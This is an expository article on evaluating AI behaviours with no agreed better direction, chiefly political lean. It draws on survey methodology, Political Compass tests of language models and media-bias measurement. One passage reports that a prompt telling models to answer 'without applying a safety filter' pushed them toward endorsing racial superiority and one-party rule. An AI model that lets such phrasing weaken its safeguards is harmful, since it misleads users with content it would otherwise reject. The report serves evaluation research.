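# Evaluating AI behaviors that have no agreed better direction

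## What it means for a behavior to have no agreed better direction

A behavioral evaluation tests how an AI system acts, not how much it knows. The companies that build language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, run many of these tests before a release, and academics and journalists run their own afterwards. The designers of most of these tests assume that one end of the scale is better, such as fewer harmful answers or fewer falsehoods. That assumption does not fit political lean or many other behaviors.

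Suppose a developer updates a model to make it better at programming. A routine check then finds that the new version argues for less immigration and stricter enforcement more often than the old one did when users ask about immigration. A voter who wants less immigration may welcome the change, while one who wants more may call it damage. The programming team, which never meant to change these answers, might want the old ones back. More careful measurement will not settle whether the model got better, worse or neither, because all of them can accept the same measurement and still disagree.

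### How a behavioral evaluation works

Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* divides an evaluation into tasks, trials and graders. A task is a single test with defined inputs and a criterion for success. Each attempt at a task is a trial, and evaluators run several trials per task because a model's output varies from run to run. A grader scores the output. Code graders are cheap but can reject valid answers in an unexpected form, while human graders are slow and expensive. AI models can grade free text but need calibration against human graders.

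*Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) applied this recipe to opinions to find out at which stage of training a model acquires its stances. The researchers sampled five answers to each of 550 questions, 50 on each of 11 topics. OpenAI's GPT-4o graded each answer by estimating the probabilities that the answer supports the topic, opposes it or stays neutral. The researchers averaged these probabilities over the five answers and then over the 50 questions to get one profile per topic. For example, a profile of 0.6 support, 0.3 neutral and 0.1 oppose on immigration would mean that the model's answers mostly favor immigration. Two of the researchers checked 100 of the grader's results by hand and found 92% agreement.

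This procedure doesn't settle whether 0.6 is a good number. A safety benchmark, meaning a standard set of tasks for comparing models, has to add that judgment. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* They call such benchmarks normative because they assess a model's potential to cause harm, whereas an ordinary benchmark describes how well it performs. Of the 210, 79% rely mainly or entirely on the share of answers that fall on one side of a binary line, such as harmful or harmless, which someone must first draw. Anthropic's guide suggests as a rule of thumb that two experts working separately would reach the same pass-or-fail verdict on a good task. Two immigration scholars could probably agree that an answer is restrictive, but they might not agree on whether it should pass.

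### Three kinds of dimension

For some behaviors, such as helping with clear crimes, less is always better. If a model gives usable instructions to ten in a thousand would-be poisoners and an update cuts that to five, the model has improved, and zero would be better still.

Refusal is different because people agree that the best level is somewhere in the middle. A model that refuses too little can help a poisoner, while one that refuses too much can turn away a nurse who asks about an overdose. Test sets often cover only one of these failures, and according to Anthropic's guide, one-sided evals create one-sided optimization. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) sorts 40 benchmarks and finds that 24 measure only safety, while one measures over-refusal. A model that refused every request could do very well on many of those 24.

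When the best level of a behavior is somewhere in the middle, one fix is to split the dimension in two. In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) turned Anthropic's published constitution for Claude into a list of 329 behaviors that a grader can score one by one, then trained models on a weighted sum of the scores. Feedback on a user's work appears in the list twice, once as "too harsh" and once as "too soft". More of either is always worse, so penalizing both favors the middle. The best middle can still depend on the setting. Gaebler and colleagues mention professional biologists in controlled research, who might properly get information that a general-purpose assistant should withhold. But within a setting, people broadly agree on what they are looking for.

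The researchers split political balance the same way, with one item for how fully an answer develops liberal arguments and another for conservative arguments, but this did not produce an agreed direction. In one version of their method, they required every desirable behavior to have a weight of zero or more and every undesirable behavior a weight of zero or less, but left the two political items unconstrained.

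A dimension of this sort is *contested*: a behavior can vary both ways along it, and informed people disagree about which way is better. In terms of preferences, write $a \succ_G b$ for "group $G$ prefers answer $a$ to answer $b$". The dimension is contested if there are two groups, $L$ and $R$, and two answers that differ only in their place on it, such that

$$a \succ_L b \quad \text{and} \quad b \succ_R a.$$

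A quality score that ranks $a$ above $b$ matches the preference of $L$, and one that ranks $b$ above $a$ matches the preference of $R$. A score that rates them equally leaves out a difference that both groups care about.

Suppose each group has a favorite spot on a scale from 0 to 10 and likes answers less the further they are from that spot in either direction. If every group's favorite is 0, less is better. If every favorite is 4, the groups agree on a middle value. Now suppose $L$'s favorite is 3 and $R$'s is 7. $L$ prefers an answer at 4 to one at 6 and $R$ prefers the reverse, but both prefer 8 to 10. The groups therefore disagree about which direction is better only between 3 and 7, and a model that moves from 8 to 10 has become worse by both groups' standards.

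American opinion on immigration is divided in roughly this way. In the June 2026 poll behind Gallup's *Americans' Support for Immigration Down, Still Strong*, 35% of US adults wanted immigration to stay at its present level, 31% wanted more and 29% wanted less. Among Democrats 47% wanted an increase, and among Republicans 48% wanted a decrease. These are pluralities, so saying that either group prefers one direction is a simplification. Opinion can also change quickly. The share of all adults who wanted a decrease fell from 55% in 2024 to 30% a year later, according to the yearly results in Gallup (2026).

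Gallup asks about policies, but the formal condition concerns a model's answers. A Republican who wants less immigration may still dislike a chatbot that campaigns for it. To learn how people rank a model's behavior, someone has to ask them about that behavior. OpenAI made a start with *Collective alignment* (2025), a survey of over 1,000 people worldwide on how models should behave. The respondents largely agreed with the company's Model Spec, its written rules for its models, and OpenAI changed some rules in response to the disagreements. People who broadly agree with a long document can still be bitterly split over a few lines of it.

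Party politics is only the best-studied case. Bhatia and colleagues list several older frameworks that researchers have since applied to language models, among them Schwartz's theory of basic values, Hofstede's cultural dimensions and Moral Foundations. All of them describe lasting differences in what people care about, and everyday requests run into these differences constantly:

- A user with a safe job asks whether to quit and start a company. The advice will reflect some tolerance for risk.
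- A junior employee thinks that a manager's instruction is foolish and asks what to do, which raises the question of how much deference authority deserves.
- Someone with a job offer abroad and ageing parents at home wants advice. Individual and collective interests pull apart here, and families and cultures weigh them differently.
- A user asks for the cheapest way to get rid of mice. The model may or may not mention that glue traps are cruel, depending on the weight it gives to animals.

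An update could shift a model on any of these without anybody noticing, since no newspaper keeps a running score of chatbots' risk tolerance.

### Disputes about values and disputes about facts

People also disagree about matters of fact, but those disagreements are different because evidence can show one side to be wrong. Bhatia and colleagues illustrate the distinction with two questions about immigration. "Should we close the gates and stop immigration?" calls for a value judgment, while "What is the current immigration rate?" has a correct answer, so an evaluator can score a response for accuracy without taking a side.

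A topic can be politically heated and still have a better direction. Timoneda (2026), in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, set a target for each of four political topics before testing six AI systems on them. On abortion and Catalan independence, the target was a neutral range, from 4 to 6 on a scale of 0 to 10. On climate change it was 10, which represented the scientific consensus that warming is human-caused and serious. On Nazism it was also 10, which represented unambiguous condemnation. Some people disagree with these last two positions, but Timoneda overrules them by citing the reports of the UN's climate panel on climate change, and the Nuremberg judgments and the Genocide Convention on Nazism. Someone has to judge whose disagreement counts as informed, and whether a topic is treated as having a better direction depends heavily on that judgment.

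Whether a behavior has an agreed better direction affects how to interpret a shift in it. xAI's Grok 4.3 averaged 9.64 on the climate scale when it had no information about the user, and 6.78 with users who had voiced strong skepticism. Timoneda treats that as a move away from the evidence. A drop of the same size on the abortion scale would be a change of position, but no consensus would make it an error. Even the climate target is not purely factual, because although "human-caused" is a finding, "serious" is partly a judgment about what matters.

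Many real questions, such as "Should the government cut immigration to make housing cheaper?", mix facts and values. Whether immigration raises housing costs, by how much, and whether a cut would lower them again are factual questions, even if they are hard to answer. How to weigh cheaper rents for residents against the interests of people who want to immigrate is a question of values. In Gallup's polling, 40% of Americans thought legal immigration has a negative effect on housing availability and costs, while 23% thought the effect was positive. Democrats were more likely than Republicans to see benefits on all seven of Gallup's economic questions. Because beliefs about facts differ by party, a grader may well label the sentence "immigration has pushed up rents here" as conservative even where it is true.

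If the updated model sounds more restrictive on immigration because it now reports the housing research correctly, that part of the change is an improvement. An evaluator can try to isolate that part by asking the factual question on its own and scoring the answer against the evidence, then asking the value question with the fact stipulated, such as "Suppose immigration raises rents in a city by 2%. Should the government cut immigration?" A changed answer to the second question more plausibly reflects a change in values. This method never fully separates facts from values, because a model can also tilt an answer by choosing which true facts to mention. Stray (2025) makes this point in *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* to argue that accuracy is not a sufficient standard.

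### Lean, reference points and signs

A model's *lean* is where its answers fall on a contested dimension. Gaebler and colleagues had a grader score each answer from −3, for one that liberal Americans would receive more favorably, to +3, for one that conservatives would. *PoliticsBench* (2026), which tests models through role-play over several turns, uses the opposite signs, from −100 for the most conservative to +100 for the most liberal, so Claude's mean of 24.79 is a liberal score.

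A lean is informative only relative to a *reference point*, which is whatever the evaluator measures it against. One option is a *neutral point*, a position someone declares to be the middle, such as the zero of a scale or the median voter. Another is a *baseline*, which is the same model before a change or a control version of it. The two can give opposite impressions of the same update. If a model moves from −2 to −0.5 on the scale of Gaebler and colleagues, its distance from neutral falls from 2 to 0.5, while its distance from baseline rises from 0 to 1.5.

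Measures also differ in whether they keep the direction of a difference. With old scores $x_i$ and new scores $y_i$ on $n$ questions, a *signed* measure and an *unsigned* one are

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(y_i - x_i) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}|y_i - x_i|.$$

If one answer moves two points to the right and another moves two points to the left, the signed average is 0 and the unsigned average is 2. A measure's name doesn't reliably show whether it is signed. For example, the "drift magnitude" used by Bhatia and colleagues is signed, although "magnitude" suggests otherwise. They subtract the earlier probability of a stance from the later one, so a stance that has become less likely gets a negative value.

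Grok's answers to political questions moved in both directions in 2025. The New York Times put 41 questions from the research organization NORC to successive versions of the chatbot, which its reporters recreated from xAI's old system prompts, the standing instructions that a company gives its model. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers to the political right* describes the method. By July 11, according to FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025), xAI's updates had moved the answers to the right on more than half of the questions, especially those on government and the economy. On about a third, mostly social issues such as abortion and discrimination, the answers had moved left. These movements would partly cancel in a signed average, while an unsigned average would hide that most of them went right. Random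 variation between samples also never cancels out in an unsigned average, so a model that has not changed will still show some drift.

### Four possible comparisons

Stray rejects the idea that evaluators can avoid choosing a reference point by requiring that the model influence nobody. Developers could train a model until conversations with it left people's voting intentions unchanged, but such a model would have learned to stop people from changing their minds even when good arguments should have persuaded them, if necessary by hiding information or lying.

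The evaluator can still make four kinds of comparison. First, they can measure how far a model's lean is from a neutral point, as Timoneda does with the range from 4 to 6. Second, they can compare the model with a baseline, which suits both accidental changes, like the immigration update, and models that researchers have steered on purpose. Third, they can set aside the model's own opinion and compare its responses to opposed requests, such as an essay for higher immigration and one for lower. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) does this by scoring models on how consistent their tone and helpfulness are across such pairs. Fourth, they can show the answers to people on both sides and compare their judgments. Stray proposes looking for the answer that the same share of each side finds fair to its own view, with that share as high as possible.

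## Asking a model where it stands: lessons from survey research

Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether the updated model has become more restrictive on immigration. The evaluator could ask the model repeatedly whether the country should admit fewer immigrants and count how often it answers yes. Pollsters have asked people such questions since the 1930s, and they learned early that the results depend on the form of the question. Two versions that seem to mean the same thing can give results 20 percentage points apart.

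### How the form of a question changes the answer

*Forbid Or Allow?*, a CBS News article by Frankovic, describes the classic example, in which Donald Rugg randomly divided a sample of Americans in half in 1940. One half heard the question "Do you think the United States should allow public speeches against democracy?" The other half heard the same question with "forbid" in place of "allow". Saying no to "allow" ought to be the same as saying yes to "forbid", but 75% would not allow the speeches and only 54% would forbid them.

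Rugg thought that "forbid" made the threat to civil liberties more obvious, according to Macmillan's textbook feature *It Depends How You Ask*. *Forbid/Allow Asymmetry in Persuasion* offers another explanation, that people want extra arguments before they back something as drastic as a ban. People without strong opinions may also turn down whichever option the interviewer offers, which would produce the same gap. *The Nature of the Forbid/Allow Asymmetry* (Holleman, 1999) found that the two verbs measure the same attitude, but people express it differently on the answer scale depending on the verb. So neither 75% nor 54% is the true share of Americans who opposed such speeches.

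Survey researchers call Rugg's design a *split-ballot experiment*. Because chance decides who hears which version, the two halves should hold much the same opinions, and any gap too large for chance must come from the wording. Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser built a research program on this design. Their deposited data collection, *Experiments in Question Wording, Form, and Context in Attitude Surveys, 1971-1980*, covers more than 200 experiments in 34 surveys. They repeated the forbid and allow comparison and tried much smaller changes. *Lack of replication or generalization?* (Silber, Tvinnereim and colleagues, 2022) describes one such experiment from 1974. When interviewers asked whether an opponent of religion should "be allowed to speak", 65.8% of Americans said yes. When the wording was "be allowed the freedom to speak", 71.7% did.

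Split ballots have an important limitation for contested dimensions. If a survey asks about hourly pay, researchers can in principle check the answers against payslips to find out which version of the question works best. Opinions have no such record to check against, so Kalton and Schuman (1982), in *The Effect of the Question on Survey Responses*, conclude that split ballots on opinion questions test consistency but usually fail to identify the best form.

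Some respondents also tend to agree with whatever statement they hear. Survey researchers call this *acquiescence*, or agreement bias, and they counter it with reversed items. Say that an evaluator scores answers so that higher means more restrictive on immigration. A respondent's position is $t$, and the habit of agreeing adds $b$ to any agreement. The statement "The country should admit fewer immigrants" then yields a score of $t + b$. For "The country should admit more immigrants", agreement counts in the open direction, so the score is $t - b$. The average of the two is

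$$\frac{(t+b)+(t-b)}{2} = t,$$

and half their difference is $b$, the agreement bias itself. A questionnaire in which every item points the same way can't separate the two. In practice a reversed item is rarely a perfect mirror image, as "forbid" and "allow" show, so the correction is approximate.

The answer options matter as well. In a 1974 experiment on the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey, adding an explicit "don't know" option to a question about how courts treat criminals raised "don't know" answers by 22%, but the ratio between the remaining answers did not change. That is reassuring, but an evaluator can't count on the ratio staying the same for other questions. Gallup's immigration question includes the present level as an option, and about a third of respondents chose it. A version that offered only "more" and "less" would push those people to one side or the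 other, and readers of the results couldn't tell them apart from people with a firm view.

Earlier questions can change later answers too. In 1948, 37% of Americans said the country should let in communist news reporters, but 73% said so among those who had first answered whether a communist country should let in American reporters. Many apparently felt bound to grant the other side a right they had just claimed for their own. Silber and colleagues report that when later researchers repeated this experiment in 36 samples, the effect was significant in the expected direction in only 36% of them, although it was clear in the pooled data.

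These effects do not necessarily cancel out over a long questionnaire. Schuman and Presser (1977), in *Question Wording as an Independent Variable in Survey Analysis*, concluded that combining items into an index is not an adequate solution. If most of the items share a slant, their sum will too.

### When a question measures different things in two groups

A wording effect is most troublesome when it is larger in one group than in another. In a British experiment from the 1970s, reproduced on a University of Auckland statistics page, half of the respondents heard a question about giving buses priority on the road, and the other half heard a version that also mentioned cars. Support was 69% without the mention of cars and 55% with it. The drop was 7 points in London (from 76% to 69%) and 22 points in Lancashire (from 62% to 40%), so London's lead over Lancashire was 14 points when the question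 left out cars and 29 points when it mentioned them.

The property that a question needs for a fair comparison is *measurement invariance*: people with the same attitude give the same answers whichever group they belong to. If $Y$ is the answer, $\theta$ the attitude and $g$ the group, invariance means

$$P(Y \mid \theta, g) = P(Y \mid \theta).$$

A simple linear version shows what goes wrong without it. Let the average answer in group $g$ be $\tau_g + \lambda\bar\theta_g$, where $\bar\theta_g$ is the group's average attitude, $\lambda$ is how strongly answers respond to attitudes, and $\tau_g$ is a push that the question gives to everyone in the group. The gap between groups $A$ and $B$ is then

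$$(\tau_A - \tau_B) + \lambda(\bar\theta_A - \bar\theta_B).$$

An evaluator sees only the total. If the question shifts both groups' answers equally, the left-hand term is zero and the gap reflects attitudes. Otherwise, some or all of the gap comes from the question. Groups can also differ in $\lambda$, in which case the same change in attitude changes their answers by different amounts.

Silber and colleagues tested the "freedom" effect on 23,370 people in the United States and ten other countries. In the United States, Canada, Germany, Taiwan and the Netherlands, the word raised support for letting the speaker talk. It had no such effect in the other six countries. They found the effect only where freedom is an especially prominent value. A pollster who used the "freedom" version everywhere would make those five countries look more tolerant, relative to the other six, than the plain version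 does. Rugg's "forbid" effect, by contrast, appeared in all 36 replications across ten countries. An effect of the same size everywhere would distort each country's figure but not change their ranking.

One remedy is the *anchoring vignette*, a short description of an imaginary person whom every respondent rates on the same scale they use for themselves. For example, a survey might ask people in two countries to rate how strict they are on immigration from 1 to 7, and then to rate "Ben, who would admit refugees but nobody else". Suppose a respondent in one country gives herself a 5 and Ben a 4, while a respondent in the other gives himself a 5 and Ben a 6. They give themselves the same rating, but she considers herself stricter than Ben and he considers himself more lenient. With several vignettes, researchers can replace each raw self-rating with its place among the vignettes, such as between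 Ben and a second imaginary person, Clara.

This works only if people use the scale the same way for Ben as for themselves, and if people in both countries picture Ben the same way. An evaluator comparing a model's answers in English and Slovenian could likewise have the model rate the same few sample positions in both languages. If the model rates Ben's position 4 in English and 6 in Slovenian, part of any difference between its ratings of its own position probably comes from how it uses the scale.

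### House effects and the need for an outside anchor

Polling firms also get different results from the same question because they recruit respondents, train interviewers and handle undecided people differently. A firm's *house effect* is its consistent tendency to get higher or lower results than other firms.

Suppose three firms poll the same election in the same week. Firm A has the left-wing candidate at 52%, Firm B at 50% and Firm C at 48%. The differences in one week could be chance, but if they persist over many weeks, an analyst can average the three firms' results each week, take each firm's difference from that average, and average those differences over time. This gives a house effect of +2 percentage points for A, 0 for B and −2 for C, which the analyst can subtract from each firm's next poll.

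Then the candidate gets 47%. The average of 50% was three points too high, so compared with the result, the firms' leans were +5, +3 and +1. Firm B looked neutral only because it sat in the middle of a group that leaned the same way, and the apparent outlier, Firm C, was the closest. No amount of extra polling by the same three firms would have revealed this. In symbols, firm $i$'s poll in week $t$ is

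$$p_{it} = \theta_t + h_i + e_{it},$$

where $\theta_t$ is true support, $h_i$ the house effect and $e_{it}$ chance error. Adding 3 to every $h_i$ and subtracting 3 from every $\theta_t$ leaves all the polls exactly as they were. The polls can reveal the differences between firms, but only something outside them, such as an election, can fix the common level. And even then, the firms' shared error might be different at the next election.

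The same reasoning applies if an evaluator gives one questionnaire to ten chatbots. The results can show that one model is to the right of the other nine, but not whether the ten together lean left or right of anything else. There is also no equivalent of an election result to check a model's measured political lean against, so an evaluator has to choose an outside reference point and defend the choice.

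*In Search of House Effects* (Smith, 1978) found 33 cases in 1970s survey archives where the General Social Survey and another organization had asked the same question within five months of each other. Ten of the 33 showed a significant difference, but most of those had possible explanations other than a house effect. For example, a 13-point gap in support for environmental spending coincided with the oil crisis of late 1973. A gap in how people remembered voting in 1968 came from the order of the candidates' names, since one survey mentioned Humphrey first and the other Nixon. The clearest house effect was that the Roper organization recorded more "don't know" answers on spending questions than the General Social Survey did.

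Smith had started from a practical worry about trends. If a newspaper cites Firm A in spring and Firm C in autumn, it will report a four-point fall even if no voter has changed sides. If it stays with Firm A, the lean cancels out:

$$(\theta_2 + h_A) - (\theta_1 + h_A) = \theta_2 - \theta_1.$$

Anyone who wants to measure change therefore has to keep the measure fixed. Asking a biased question twice in the same way can measure change better than asking two good questions that differ. According to a 1981 study listed in NORC's *Methodological reports*, differences in format, wording, placement and order artificially increase the variation in responses.

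The cancellation depends on the bias staying constant. In *The Effect of Question Wording on Public Support for Government Spending*, Rasinski found consistent wording effects from 1984 to 1986, but such effects can fade over longer periods. Frankovic points to a 1989 survey in which 34% of Americans would "forbid" a speech by an admitted communist and 35% would "not allow" it, so the gap had nearly vanished on that topic.

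With a language model, the measure includes the question, the answer options, the system prompt, the language, the sampling settings and the grader. If an evaluator switches to a newer grader in the same week as the developer updates the model, either change could explain a different score on immigration. Scores also vary randomly between runs.

### Early tests of political questionnaires on models

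Much of the early work on the politics of language models used the Political Compass Test, a website quiz from 2001. It has 62 statements, such as "the freer the market, the freer the people". Respondents rate each one on a four-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", with no middle option. The site turns the answers into two scores from −10 to +10, one from economic left to right and the other from libertarian to authoritarian.

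Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, found 12 earlier studies that had given the Political Compass Test to language models. Ten of them had used prompts meant to make the model pick one of the test's four answers. The researchers put the questions to ten models without such prompts. Every model often failed to pick an answer, and four never picked one. The researchers then read 100 of the unusable replies. In 95 of them the model stressed that it could not express an opinion, and in 63 it gave arguments for both sides. The test has no middle option, a problem familiar to survey researchers. If a model usually responds by setting out both sides, a forced choice is weak evidence of how it usually behaves.

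Next, Röttger and colleagues kept the forced-choice instruction the same and changed only the opening phrase, for instance from "your opinion" to "your view". This reversed some answers. Across ten such phrasings, answers from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 contradicted each other on 23 of the 62 statements, and its coordinates ranged from (−1.5, −1.9) to (−3.2, −4.4). Those points are farther apart than Joe Biden and Donald Trump were on the same chart in 2020. Human answers depend on wording too, but the researchers judged the models' instability to be clearly more extreme.

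They also had two models write short opinion pieces, such as blog posts, about each statement. On 19 of the 62 statements, GPT-3.5 mostly agreed in the multiple-choice format and mostly disagreed when it wrote freely. Mistral 7B, a small open model, did the same on 23. Neither model moved from disagreement to agreement on any statement. Agreement bias in the multiple-choice format would produce this one-way pattern, but so would a tendency to disagree in opinion pieces.

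Reversed items can help to tell these apart. Faulborn, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *Only a Little to the Left*, took 89 statements from the Political Compass and from the World Values Survey, an academic survey with a documented method. For each statement they made one paraphrase and one version that expressed the opposite political position. With ten different introductions, this gave 30 ways to ask about each statement. They put them all to 11 models three times, for 88,110 answers in total. Their score for each political side is the share of answers that agree with that side's statements minus the share that disagree, and the overall lean is

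$$\frac{\text{Bias}_{\text{right}} - \text{Bias}_{\text{left}}}{2}.$$

A model that agrees with every statement gets +1 for each side and an overall lean of 0, but it would have looked partisan on a one-sided list.

Faulborn and colleagues found that models trained to follow instructions generally leaned left, that the size of the lean was often unstable, and that the Political Compass exaggerated it for some models, including GPT-3.5. Calling the lean exaggerated assumes that the World Values Survey is the right baseline. There are good reasons to trust that survey more, since the Political Compass includes items like "Astrology accurately explains many things", but the comparison shows only that the two questionnaires give different results, as two polling firms might.

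Despite such results, *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) defends using the Political Compass, citing David Rozado's 2024 finding that models lean in the same direction across many questionnaires. The results of Röttger and colleagues partly fit this finding, because both models they tested with varied phrasing stayed in the libertarian-left quarter of the chart under all ten phrasings, even though their positions within it moved around. Agreement among questionnaires makes it unlikely that the direction is a quirk of one of them. But like the agreement among Firms A, B and C, it can't rule out a slant that all the questionnaires share.

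### Three hundred ways to give the same test

The models in those studies are now several generations old. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) reports a more systematic test, which gave the Political Compass to eight open models. Four were from Google's Gemma 3 family, with 1 to 27 billion parameters, and four from Alibaba's Qwen 3 family, with 4 to 32 billion. The test sampled different ways of asking the questions instead of using only one.

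They listed the choices that an evaluator has to make: which of 14 languages to use, whether to include an introduction, how to phrase the instruction, whether to put the question or the options first, whether to label the options with letters or numbers, and how to order the options. For runs in which the model played a political role, they also varied the length and wording of the role description. Together, these choices give 134,400 combinations. The researchers drew 300 of them using Latin hypercube sampling, which makes each value of each choice appear about equally often, so each language appeared about 21 times.

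In the main test, the researchers read off the probability that the model assigned to each of the four options for each statement, instead of having it write out an answer. They then computed the coordinates that these probabilities imply. They also combined results from four arrangements of the options and their labels, so that a habit of choosing the first option, or the letter A, would cancel out. Without that step, a model that always picked "strongly disagree" because it came first would score 0 on the economic axis and +4.36 on the social axis, which looks like a fairly authoritarian position. The economic score would be 0 because agreement points left on half of the 18 economic items and right on the other half. The 43 social items split 31 to 12, so identical answers to them don't cancel out.

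The larger models leaned toward the libertarian left on average, as in earlier studies, but the way of asking moved them around:

- A change of language often shifted a coordinate by 0.5 to 0.8 points. For scale, Gemma 3 12B's average position on the economic axis was −2.73.
- One introduction told the model to accept each statement's premise "without applying a safety filter". In a chat version of the test, this moved all 12 model variants toward the authoritarian end, by between 0.59 and 3.12 points.
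- When Qwen models reasoned at length before answering in chat, their economic scores were 0.33 points further left on average than when they answered without reasoning.
- The gap between chat with reasoning and the main multiple-choice test was 1.91 points on the economic axis and 1.54 on the social axis. Only 12 prompts per model matched exactly across the two procedures, so these two figures are rough.

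The "safety filter" result looks a lot like agreement bias caused by an instruction. Its largest effects included more agreement with statements endorsing racial superiority, the efficiency of a one-party state, and astrology. These statements have little in common politically, but the model would normally object to all of them.

With reasoning switched on, the Qwen models' social scores typically varied only about half as much from prompt to prompt, but they also shifted somewhat overall. The greater consistency doesn't establish that the scores are more accurate, though an evaluator might prefer that setting as more precise. The two settings differed in other ways, such as the amount of randomness in sampling, so the reasoning itself may not have caused all of these changes.

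Language had a large effect, but a model playing a libertarian leftist stayed closer to that corner of the chart than to the opposite one in all the languages. Debevc and colleagues think the models probably apply the same broad political map in every language, while translation and other language-specific quirks shift the coordinates. If so, a model may look more left-wing in French than in Persian because the questionnaire lacks invariance between the two languages, rather than because the model has absorbed French politics.

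### Why a small model in the center may have no view

Gemma 3 1B, the smallest model, landed near the center of the chart. It would be easy to report it as the most politically neutral of the eight. But random guessing also lands in the center, and so does any habit that depends only on the position or label of an option. (Whether the center of the chart is neutral in any political sense is a separate question.)

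To tell balanced answers from random ones, Debevc and colleagues looked at each model's most likely answer to each statement. They measured the share of these answers that pointed toward the libertarian left and the share that were extreme ("strongly agree" or "strongly disagree"). Random guessing would give 0.50 on both measures.

| Model and condition | Answers pointing libertarian left (economic / social) | Extreme answers (economic / social) |
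|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.50 / 0.50 | 0.79 / 0.78 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.71 / 0.70 | 0.61 / 0.57 |
| Gemma 3 27B, told to play a centrist | 0.64 / 0.71 | 0.21 / 0.26 |

A moderate person would mostly give mild answers. The 1B model gave strong answers almost four times out of five, and they canceled out because they pointed in each direction equally often. The 27B model did give mild answers when it played a centrist, but most of them still pointed the same way as before.

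In the role-playing runs, a further check, Gemma 3 12B scored +6.94 on the economic axis as a supporter of free markets and −7.42 as a Marxist, so it must have been responding to the content of the statements. The 1B model stayed near the center in every role, so the questionnaire probably can't detect any position it might have. An evaluator who finds a model in the center can run the same check before calling it balanced, because a central score is little evidence of balance if the model can't leave the center on request.

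### Sampling prompts instead of people

Most of the survey toolkit carries over to models, and some of it works better. An evaluator can put both the "forbid" and the "allow" version of a question to the same model in separate conversations, whereas a pollster has to split people into random halves because a person's first answer would affect the second. Starting a new conversation for every question also removes the effect of question order, and models don't get bored. Reversed items, a middle option and shuffled answers take almost no effort to add. The human tendency to give respectable answers has a rough parallel in models. Debevc and colleagues found that when the prompt reminded a model that it was taking a political test, most runs moved slightly toward the center.

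Survey researchers usually assume that a respondent has one position $t$, which a question measures with error. That assumption doesn't carry over to models. Röttger and colleagues suggest that models lie somewhere between a single stable persona and a mixture of many. On some statements, their models gave the same answer whatever the prompt. On others, each new phrasing was more like a fresh draw from a range of opinions. For the latter, there may be no true answer that better wording would uncover, and the evaluator can only describe how the answers are distributed over some set of prompts.

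This changes what asking thousands of times can achieve. Debevc and colleagues split the total variance of a coordinate $C$ over prompts $s$ into two parts:

$$\operatorname{Var}(C) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[\operatorname{Var}(C \mid s)]}_{\text{same prompt, different answers}} + \underbrace{\operatorname{Var}(\mathbb{E}[C \mid s])}_{\text{different prompts}}.$$

Repeating one prompt averages away only the part that comes from asking in the same way and getting different answers. Suppose an evaluator runs the questionnaire with $m$ randomly chosen prompt versions, $n$ times each. If the typical variation is $\sigma_r$ between repeats and $\sigma_w$ between versions, the average has a standard error of

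$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_w^2}{m} + \frac{\sigma_r^2}{mn}}.$$

If $\sigma_w = 0.8$ and $\sigma_r = 1$, ten thousand runs of a single version leave an error of 0.8 points, hardly better than a handful of runs. A hundred versions with a hundred runs each reduce the error to 0.08 with the same total number of runs. Turning off the randomness in a model's answers doesn't help. Debevc and colleagues found that this made the capable models' answers vary less on any one prompt but more with small changes in the prompt, so the total uncertainty stayed about the same.

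A sample of prompts, however large, should represent the requests that a model's users send, just as a pollster's sample should represent a population of voters. Debevc and colleagues give Slovenian and English equal weight in their 300 configurations, which is sensible for studying the effect of language but does not match how people use the models. Röttger and colleagues recommend testing on prompts that resemble a particular use, and limiting any claim about a model's lean to that use. For the immigration update, an evaluator might collect the kinds of questions that users ask about immigration, vary their wording, and put the same set to the old and new versions. Most of those users will want an explanation, a summary or a draft rather than a choice between "agree" and "strongly agree", so any lean will be in the text the model writes.

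## Reading a position from text: lessons from measuring media bias

Suppose a user asks the updated model why rents have risen, and two of the six paragraphs in its answer are about immigration. The answer has no "agree" or "disagree" to count, so an evaluator who wants to place it on a scale has to pick a feature of the text, such as the experts it cites or the phrases it uses, and find a rule that turns this feature into a position. Researchers who study newspapers and television have the same problem. Two of their best-known methods compare news reports with speeches by politicians, because there are already ways to score politicians from left to right.

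### Matching newspapers to politicians

*A Measure of Media Bias* (Groseclose and Milyo, 2005) compared the news reporting of 20 American outlets with speeches in Congress. It started with the scores that Americans for Democratic Action, a liberal pressure group, gives members of Congress for their votes. Higher scores are more liberal, and a centrist gets about 50 on the version used in the paper.

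Their assistants searched the Congressional Record from 1993 to 2002 for citations of 200 think tanks and policy groups, then searched the outlets' news stories for the same groups. They skipped editorials and any citation that criticized the group or labeled it, as in "the conservative Heritage Foundation". If a newspaper cited one group twice as often as another, the researchers gave it the score of the kind of legislator who cited the two in the same ratio, so nobody had to decide whether a think tank was liberal.

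With many groups, this takes a statistical model. When a legislator with score $x$ cites a group, the probability that it is group $j$ is

$$P(j \mid x) = \frac{e^{a_j + b_j x}}{\sum_k e^{a_k + b_k x}}.$$

The number $a_j$ covers everything apart from ideology that makes people cite the group, such as a reputation for good research. The number $b_j$ is larger for groups that appeal more to liberals. For each news outlet, the researchers replaced $x$ with an unknown score $c$, and they looked for the values of $a$, $b$ and $c$ that best fitted all the citations.

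Take just the Heritage Foundation and the more liberal Brookings Institution. Groseclose and Milyo set both of Heritage's numbers to zero and estimated Brookings's $b$ at 0.038. Suppose that Brookings's $a$ is −1.9, so that a legislator at 50 cites the two equally often. An outlet that cites Brookings twice as often as Heritage then has

$$\ln 2 = -1.9 + 0.038c, \qquad \text{so } c \approx 68.$$

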